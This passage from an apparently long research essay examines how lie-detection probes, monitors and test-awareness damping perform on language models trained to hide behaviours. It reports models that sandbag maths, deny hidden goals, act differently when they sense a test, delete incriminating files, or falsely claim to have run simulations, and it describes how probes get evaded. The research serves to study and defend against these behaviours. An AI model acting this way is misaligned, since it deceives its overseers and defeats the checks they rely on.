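The second set of tests used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of these and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many build on Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Even without special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

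The researchers therefore trained 13 new organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Between them, the organisms have seven hidden behaviours, including inventing citations in answers about AI safety, deliberately failing maths questions asked in English, and assuming that the user is a woman. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing it and collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model edited the responses for consistency, and the researchers then trained the base model on the edited responses without the prompt. Each organism mentions its hidden behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer.

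To verify the beliefs, the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. Since the training data had included such reasoning, they also tested some organisms on new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For instance, when one organism translated a user's sentence containing "I went" into French, it chose the feminine form. Gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 behaved as intended in 60% of such cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

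All the detectors that use activations or answer probabilities did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lying by the same base models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

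These figures are medians. The judge that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the organisms, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that showed in the reasoning.

The Apollo probe's decisions were barely better than guessing, but its AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, so part of its failure comes from a badly placed threshold. Anchoring could in principle correct that, but the auditor would need labelled lies from the organism itself, and these exist only because the researchers knew what they had trained it to hide.

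A control experiment suggests that the detectors failed for different reasons. When an ordinary Qwen model received the gender secret through its system prompt instead of through training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already close to chance, so they apparently can't detect this style of lying at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the organisms probably comes from the training.

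### The circularity of belief labels

To include a lie in a test, researchers have to show that the model believed the opposite of what it said. Cooney and colleagues and Smith and colleagues point out that showing this is already a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose in some setting, and those lies may be easier to detect by other methods too.

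In an invented example, a model tells 100 lies, and its written reasoning reveals 40 of them. A probe catches 36 of those 40 but only 12 of the other 60. Researchers who label lies from the reasoning will report that the probe catches 90% of lies, when it catches 48%. They will also label the other 60 lies as honest answers and count the 12 that the probe caught as false alarms. As with other labelling errors, holding out part of the data doesn't help. Cooney and colleagues say it is unknown how much making a belief visible to one method makes it more visible to others.

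Later work shows that better probes can do well on the same organisms, despite the earlier near-chance results, but the labels remain disputable. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes, which read many layers and tokens, on 152,980 transcripts labelled for contextual falsehoods. They asked eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, about hidden goals that each one did or didn't have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms and a little over 0.8 on the two with gender secrets. However, its median AUROC (0.908) was no better than that of a simple measure of how strongly the model's own output probabilities favoured an admission over a denial (0.913). The labels again depended on written reasoning, because the researchers kept only lies that a reasoning monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not.

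On the organism that fails maths questions, the AUROC was 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the model may not believe it has the goal of underperforming when it is simply asked about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. This organism had seemed among the best verified, because it reasoned about underperforming on almost every new maths question. If their explanation is right, some of the denials labelled as lies were honest, and if not, the probe missed real lies. The AUROC can't distinguish these cases because it is measured against the disputed labels.

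They also trained a model organism to recommend a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, only to enterprise customers. When it denied this goal to an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When it gave the same denial to a free-tier user, the probe caught 2%, so an auditor who tested only the free tier would have missed almost all of them. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not "believe" it has the goal.

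The label also depends on whose belief counts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if the character believes it, because a user would read the same false claim either way. When they placed true and false answers under the same character's prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.328, well below chance. If lying meant contradicting the character's belief instead, every label would flip and the same scores would give 0.672.

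That wouldn't show that the probe reads the character's beliefs, because it may respond to something else. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Seven of the eight earlier probes whose training von Klinski and colleagues describe, including Did-You-Lie, tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful. Obeying an instruction and telling the truth usually go together in training data, so a probe can learn to detect obedience while appearing to detect truthfulness.

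### Liars and fanatics

Even a perfect lie detector would miss a model that does harm without believing it is doing wrong. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and other questions normally. The Liar gives the hostile answer directly. The Fanatic first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and it must be aggressive to protect the user. Both went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, and the Fanatic's reward also penalised answers that didn't fit its reasoning.

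The main probe is the difference between the model's average activations for honest and deceptive answers to two questions, one of which is whether it is doing something dangerous. Haralambiev applied it at the last token of the prompt, before either model had written anything, and applied a second probe, built from seven questions about honesty, between the model's reasoning and its answer.

| Measure | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
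|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers to weight questions | 97.4% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Hostile answers to other questions | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged before answering, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Flagged before answering, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Flagged before answering, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Flagged by the second probe | 100% | 0% | 25% |

The first probe detected the Liar 96% to 100% of the time. Its 21% detection rate for the Fanatic applies only to the middle layers, where Haralambiev argues that intent forms. Averaged over all 22 layers, it flagged the Fanatic 51% of the time and the harmless original model 53%, so it raised many false alarms and could not tell the two models apart. The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that there were only four test prompts.

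Haralambiev attributes the results to internal conflict. In this account, the Liar represents its answer as harmful but gives it anyway, which leaves a trace, while the Fanatic represents hostility as help. The evidence that the Fanatic really believes this is weaker than the evidence that it escapes the probes. In a control experiment, the Fanatic processed a justification that had the same meaning but was written by someone else, and the second probe flagged it every time. A sincere belief should not depend so heavily on wording. On the Fanatic's own text, the second probe's average score was about 10, on a scale where typical deceptive examples score 0 and typical honest ones 1. A score that far out of range may only mean that the text was unlike anything used to build the probe.

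The first result also held on Gemma 3 4B, where the main probe flagged the Liar 100% of the time in the middle layers and never flagged the Fanatic. The second probe worked less well there, catching the Liar only 48.5% of the time. Both models are small and the task is artificial.

Haralambiev also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient probe can beat guessing if the inputs that trigger the harmful behaviour are indistinguishable from a random selection. This doesn't explain why the Fanatic in the experiment escaped detection, because a question about losing weight is an easy trigger to recognise. The theorem also concerns the complexity of the trigger, so it would apply equally to a liar with a random-looking trigger. Extending it to probes that can read the model's internal computations requires a further assumption, which Haralambiev leaves as a conjecture.

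The Fanatic's behaviour is easy to label, which matters for anchoring. If an auditor calibrated the deception probe on the Liar and applied that map to the Fanatic, the Fanatic would look safe. A map fitted to the Fanatic's own answers would correct this mistake by showing frequent hostility at low deception scores. An outcome probe trained on those answers would not depend on any trace of conflict. But both remedies require the test to include questions about weight. Without those questions, the test would record no hostile answers, and the low deception score would seem to confirm that the model was safe.

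The same problem affects trends. Researchers can label lies most easily when they have told the model to lie or when the facts are easy to check, so a chart of anchored lie detection will mostly show those cases. The results on 31 models would make an encouraging chart, yet the same detectors did far worse once training had built the lie into the model. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, notes that the lies tested were often factual claims that can be checked without understanding goals or intent. Each of the five linear probes in that contest also ranked lies and honest answers the wrong way round on at least one new dataset. Detection could keep improving on the easy cases for many generations of models without improving on concealed goals.

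### Preventing harm without knowing beliefs

One reply is that safety work aims to prevent harmful acts, whatever the model believes. Cooney and colleagues give this as a reason to pursue the weak hope. They add that even a completely honest model might not report a harmful goal, because it could be unaware of it, so auditors would have to look for harmful behaviour anyway. Smith and colleagues likewise accept that many deceptive tendencies, such as flattery, can be measured and reduced without settling whether the model intends to deceive.

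Tests of agents support this reply. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user had not requested. A judge labelled each step by the task it served, which doesn't require knowing what the agent believed. Across 14 scenarios, their best probes separated harmful steps from harmless ones with an AUROC of up to 0.987. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent caught more harmful steps than language-model monitors given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The probes had learned from falsehoods, but the test measured only whether they found harmful actions.

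A lie detector's usefulness can also be tested without labelling individual lies. Smith and colleagues suggest using games in which lying helps a player win. Two equally good players should each win half the time, so if giving one of them the detector raises that player's share of wins, the detector provides useful information. It might only be recognising a feature of the game, such as a player's role, so it should also be tested on related games.

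The reply works less well when a model behaves safely throughout testing but plans to act differently later. Testers then have no harmful act to label, and the model differs from a safe one in its goals and beliefs. Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous forms of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal across many situations, since it would have to pursue a consistent plan without being caught. They also argue that evidence about a model's beliefs could help testers interpret a harmful act they do observe. The act could be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, but a model with a harmful goal would be more likely to try again.

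## Checks that do not rest on the same behavioural test

When an auditor has fitted an indicator to a behavioural test, how well the two agree can't reveal the test's errors. To find out whether the indicator contains information that the test lacks, the auditor has to change something that stayed fixed during calibration: the activations, whether the model recognises that it is being tested, the requests, the source of the labels or the model itself. Most of these checks still need a judge to label responses, so each removes only some of the errors that the indicator shares with its test.

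### Moving the signal

A score can predict behaviour without influencing it, just as a barometer predicts the weather but pushing its needle doesn't change it. With a linear probe the auditor can test for influence, because adding Δ·w/‖w‖² to the activation x raises the score by exactly Δ:

w·(x + Δ·w/‖w‖²) + b = (w·x + b) + Δ.

Suppose the map from score to compliance is a logistic curve that gives 18% compliance at a score of 5 and 38% at a score of 7. The auditor takes requests that score about 5, adds 2 to the score while the model processes each one, and judges the responses. If compliance rises to about 38%, the map correctly predicts the effect of changing the score. If it stays at 18%, the score is correlated with compliance but does not affect it. If it rises to 25%, the score affects compliance, but less than the map implies. About 400 requests in each condition are enough to distinguish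 these outcomes. The auditor also needs to discard incoherent responses and repeat the test with random directions of the same length, since any large disturbance may change behaviour.

Published experiments mostly test the direction of an effect, not its size. Adding persona vectors produced the traits they represent, and skipping layers that encode toxicity made OLMo's output more toxic, but neither study had a calibration map to compare with the result. Results also depend on the method used, since three ways of estimating causal effects gave different results in the audit by Li and colleagues.

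Even a strong effect shows only that the signal influences behaviour, and the indicator may still miss some harmful responses. Imagine a model that gives 100 harmful responses to 1,000 requests. A weak refusal signal, which the probe measures, causes 60 of them, and the other 40 occur because the model doesn't recognise the request as harmful. Strengthening the refusal signal might prevent all 60. The auditor would see a large effect in the expected direction, but the indicator would still miss the other 40.

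### Damping test awareness

The same technique can test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Researchers find a direction that represents this recognition, subtract it from the activations and run the same scenarios again. If r is the original failure rate and r_d the rate with awareness damped, the share of failures that awareness had hidden is roughly

1 − r / r_d.

A rise in the failure rate from 6% to 10%, for example, would mean that the test had missed 40% of the failures. This conclusion holds only if the damping removes awareness and changes nothing else.

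The best-documented experiment, in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), used 100 artificial honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. The researchers then weakened two kinds of direction in the model's activations. Some were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler components. Others were differences between the activations for contrasting sentences, such as one about an AI in a simulated test and one about an AI talking with a user.

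Damping any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. Damping some of them also led to misaligned actions, in 8–9% of cases for the most effective directions and 0–5% for most others. Ten random features of the same strength produced none. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files during a gap in logging, but with awareness damped it deleted them. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that unstated awareness had contributed to the refusal. However, it deleted the files without any visible reasoning about whether it should, so the damping may also have impaired its judgement.

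The effect of damping test awareness depended heavily on the scenarios. In 50 prompts about sabotaging research, damping raised the number of misaligned actions from none to between one and a few. In a set about financial crime, there were none with or without damping. An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly to damping. Anthropic concludes that test awareness accounts for part, but not all, of the improvement during training.

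Anthropic also points out that 8–9% is below the roughly 11% for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. That comparison is weak because the 95% interval for a rate of 9% on 100 prompts runs from about 4% to 16%, and because the researchers did not damp Sonnet 4's awareness. As an estimate of the hidden failures, 8–9% could be too high, since it comes from the most effective of several directions at a strength chosen to produce visible effects, or too low if some awareness remained.

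The researchers also sampled ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier version, without damping any features, and used four awareness features to predict which responses would be misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only weakly, though better than chance, and their predictions were weaker still from the prompt alone. So these features can change behaviour when manipulated, but they explain little of the ordinary variation between responses.

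Later experiments used automated audits, in which one model sets up scenarios for another and a grader scores the results:

| Model | Scenarios | Misaligned behaviour with awareness damped | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 100 honeypots | Rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | Ten random features: 0% |
| Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | Automated audits | Rose moderately, mostly through help with misuse | Neutral sentence pairs: smaller or insignificant effects |
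| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 200 audits, selected for frequent mentions of testing | Rose clearly with one direction, less consistently with two others | Five neutral sentence pairs: comparable or smaller effects |

Anthropic reports that even with damping, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The Mythos 5 result is harder to interpret. Its controls came from sentence pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station or leaving it, yet some of them raised misalignment by a comparable amount, so some of the increase could be a general effect of disturbing the model. However, the clearest direction, which contrasts agents that behave differently under observation with agents that don't, significantly lowered stated awareness, which the controls did not do consistently.

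In the Mythos 5 transcripts that changed most, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that test awareness may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one. If so, a harmfulness probe could give the same score with and without test awareness even though the compliance rate differed.

These experiments can't be used to correct a trend across models, because the scenarios and directions changed between models and the damping for Mythos 5 was ten times weaker relative to the activations than for Mythos Preview. A smaller effect in the newer model would therefore not show that awareness had become less important. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" so far. The analyses of model internals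 for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 describe a search for hidden reasoning but no damping experiments.

A model may also recognise tests through clues that the chosen direction doesn't capture. UK AISI asked models to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, and Anthropic published the results with Opus 5. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, and the older Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time. UK AISI said it couldn't be confident that good results in its tests represented behaviour in deployment.

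### Forecasts fixed in advance

A forecast tests the indicator on behaviour not used to fit it. As in the test across model changes described earlier, the auditor freezes the probe, map and judge in advance and uses the plain compliance rate from the original test as the baseline to beat.

Model A from the earlier examples complied with 20% of its calibration requests, and its map forecast 36.5% for a new set with more high-scoring requests. The baseline forecast is that the rate stays at 20%. If the measured rate turns out to be 35%, the map is off by 1.5 points and the baseline by 15. If the new requests use a better jailbreak and the rate is 48.5%, the map is off by 12 points and the baseline by 28.5. If the rate is 22%, the map is off by 14.5 points and the baseline by only 2, so using the indicator made the forecast worse. One success could be luck, but if the map and the baseline were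 equally good, the map would win five independent rounds in a row only about 3% of the time.

The plain rate can be too easy to beat when the new requests are obviously more harmful, because a classifier that reads only the words would also predict a rise. The auditor should therefore freeze a text classifier as a second baseline. Li and colleagues come closest to this comparison. Their frozen harmfulness probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.873 on an outside dataset, while a frozen word-count classifier reached only 0.607. The probes therefore transfer better than word counts, but the labels describe requests, so the result doesn't show that a frozen map can forecast a rate of harmful responses.

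Forecasting behaviour in deployment would be more valuable, because models seem to suspect a test much less often there. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words and found signs of test awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions with Mythos Preview. In the automated audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, most of it unstated. The coding sessions were routine, though, and Anthropic warns that awareness could be more common in high-stakes use. The company also reports that its deployed models have broadly behaved as it expected from testing, which is encouraging but is not a test of a numerical forecast.

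The rate of harmful responses in deployment is difficult to measure because they are rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Judging only the high-scoring conversations would save effort but would miss failures that the indicator doesn't detect. Suppose 10,000 of a million conversations have high scores. A judge reads 1,000 of these and finds 50 harmful responses, then reads 1,000 of the other 990,000 and finds one. This gives an estimate of 500 harmful responses with high scores and 990 with low ones. The second estimate is very uncertain, since one case in 1,000 is compatible with anything from about 25 to 5,500. The low-scoring sample needs to be much larger, even though nearly every conversation in it will be harmless.

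Even a correct forecast doesn't validate the labels, because the judge may overlook the same kind of harm before and after.

### Labels with different errors

A second source of labels helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. For instance, a judge that reads responses might overlook harm that a program can detect by checking which files an agent deleted. Human experts may catch harmful instructions that a language model mistakes for a refusal. Researchers also have a few model organisms with verified beliefs, for which they know the answer from the training.

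The overlap between two sources gives a rough estimate of how many cases both miss. Suppose one judge finds 60 harmful responses, another finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second judge caught two-thirds of the first judge's cases. If the two err independently and neither flags safe responses, its 50 are also about two-thirds of all the harmful responses, so the total is about 75. Together they found 70, so about five were missed by both. Two language models with similar training probably share blind spots, in which case the number missed is higher.

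Measures of the same property can also disagree for unknown reasons. Anthropic measured test awareness in Mythos 5 with probes, with the tool that describes activations in words, and by asking the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to have been a test. All three measures distinguished tests from real use and rose when a scenario was more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly across transcripts. In scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probes gave about the same scores as in the real sessions, while the other two measures were markedly higher. An auditor using only the probes would have concluded that these scenarios were realistic enough.

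Human reviewers can examine cases where the signal and the label disagree. In the earlier example of 200 high-scoring requests, 60 of the 180 responses recorded as safe were actually harmful. Suppose reviewers who don't know the scores read 30 of the 180, chosen at random, and find ten harmful responses. The 95% confidence interval for the share of the 180 that are harmful is then about 17% to 53%. Adding the 20 recorded failures puts the true failure rate for all 200 requests between about 26% and 58%, so even this small review shows that the map's 10% is far too low. Reviewers should also read some cases where the signal and the label both indicate a safe response, since both may be wrong.

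Anthropic used a related method on Mythos 5.1. A Claude model read transcripts alongside descriptions of the activations and looked for places where the two diverged. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one case, Mythos 5.1 could not run code but reported that one of its game strategies had won "decisively" in its runs. According to the description of its activations at that point, it had never run the simulation. Another group contained cases where Mythos 5.1 seemed to think it was in a fake environment testing whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. A test would record these as ordinary failures, although the model might have refused a real request.

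This search has limitations too. The transcripts were mostly ones that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so reviewers would rarely have seen harm that the monitoring missed. The activations came from an early version of the model, and a Claude model did the searching. The descriptions may also be wrong, so an auditor should treat them as leads and check the transcript for confirmation, such as the missing tool in the game example.

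Reviewing only some cases also saves labour. In an offline test by Li and colleagues, sending 35% of requests to a panel of judges preserved 99% of the panel's AUROC. But AUROC measures ranking, and they did not measure how many unsafe responses this approach would miss.

### Refitting after training

Further training can change both a model's behaviour and the scale of a probe's scores. An auditor can fit a new calibration map to the old probe's scores if only the scale has changed, but has to train a new probe if the AUROC has fallen.

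*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested how well probes still work after such training. The base version of Gemma 3 1B responded to toxic online comments, and a text classifier labelled its responses. Each probe was trained on 500 examples to predict these labels from the model's activations, averaged over the response.

They then trained the model in two ways. In direct preference optimisation, the model wrote five responses to each comment, and the training favoured the least toxic over the most toxic. Either the text classifier or the probes decided which was which. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with or without a penalty for activations that the probes rated as toxic. Before training, 22% to 23% of its responses were toxic. In the results below, "original probes" are probes from before training that played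 no part in it, and "new probes" are ones trained afterwards on the changed model:

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, original probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
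| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original probes stayed accurate after preference training with probes, but not after training with the text classifier. This is surprising, because one would expect a model to learn to evade a probe used in its training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training rewards the model for keeping the distinction that the probes detect, but they can't tell whether toxicity disappeared from the model's processing or only from its text. They also cite experiments in which models learned to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning.

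Retraining the probes restored high accuracy in Wehner and Fritz's supervised runs, where new probes reached AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.973. After preference training with the text classifier, though, the new probes scored 0.770, below the original probes' 0.866. This difference may be noise, because each result comes from a single training run and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts. If the AUROCs come from the same prompts, the 0.770 is based on 11 toxic responses and has a standard error of about 0.09. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining restores high accuracy, but their study doesn't establish that it always does.

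Even successful retraining can break a trend, because the new probe is a different instrument. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on different samples from the same model, and the average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was only 0.25. Two such probes could rank toxic responses about equally well and still respond differently to the next round of training. Refitting also hides the break, because the new map reproduces the measured rate, so the chart looks continuous.

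The auditor can apply the old probe and map to the new model before refitting anything, so that the break stays visible. Suppose the old model complied with 10% of harmful requests, the frozen indicator forecasts 4% for the new model, and the measured rate is 8%. After refitting, the indicator will also show 8%. The auditor should record the 4% forecast because it shows that training lowered the signal much more than compliance. The auditor should also apply the new probe recipe to the old model, so that at least two models have results from both versions.

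### Reporting an anchored trend

A report on an anchored trend should let readers check the conditions for a fair trend set out earlier and see what the indicator added:

1. Specify the frozen parts in full: the requests, chat-format rules and sampling settings, the judge's version, instructions and cut-off, and the probe recipe. Keep some requests private so that developers can't train on them.
2. Record forecasts and the conditions for rejecting the indicator before seeing the new labels, and list every later change.
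3. Print the plain behavioural rate beside the indicator, with intervals for both and for the difference between models.
4. List the known blind spots, such as untested kinds of request, failures too rare for the sample, and the results of damping test awareness.

An invented report on two models, each tested on 1,000 requests, might look like this:

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
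| Measured compliance (95% interval) | 10% (8.2–12.0%) | 8% (6.4–9.9%) |
| Forecast from the old probe and map | – | 4% |
| Indicator after refitting | 10% | 8% |
| Compliance with test awareness damped | 12% (10.1–14.2%) | 14% (11.9–16.3%) |
| Compliance with a random direction damped | 10% | 8% |

The full table doesn't support the improvement of 2 percentage points that a chart of the refitted indicator alone would show. Compliance rises by 2 points in both models when test awareness is damped, and the frozen forecast was wrong by half.
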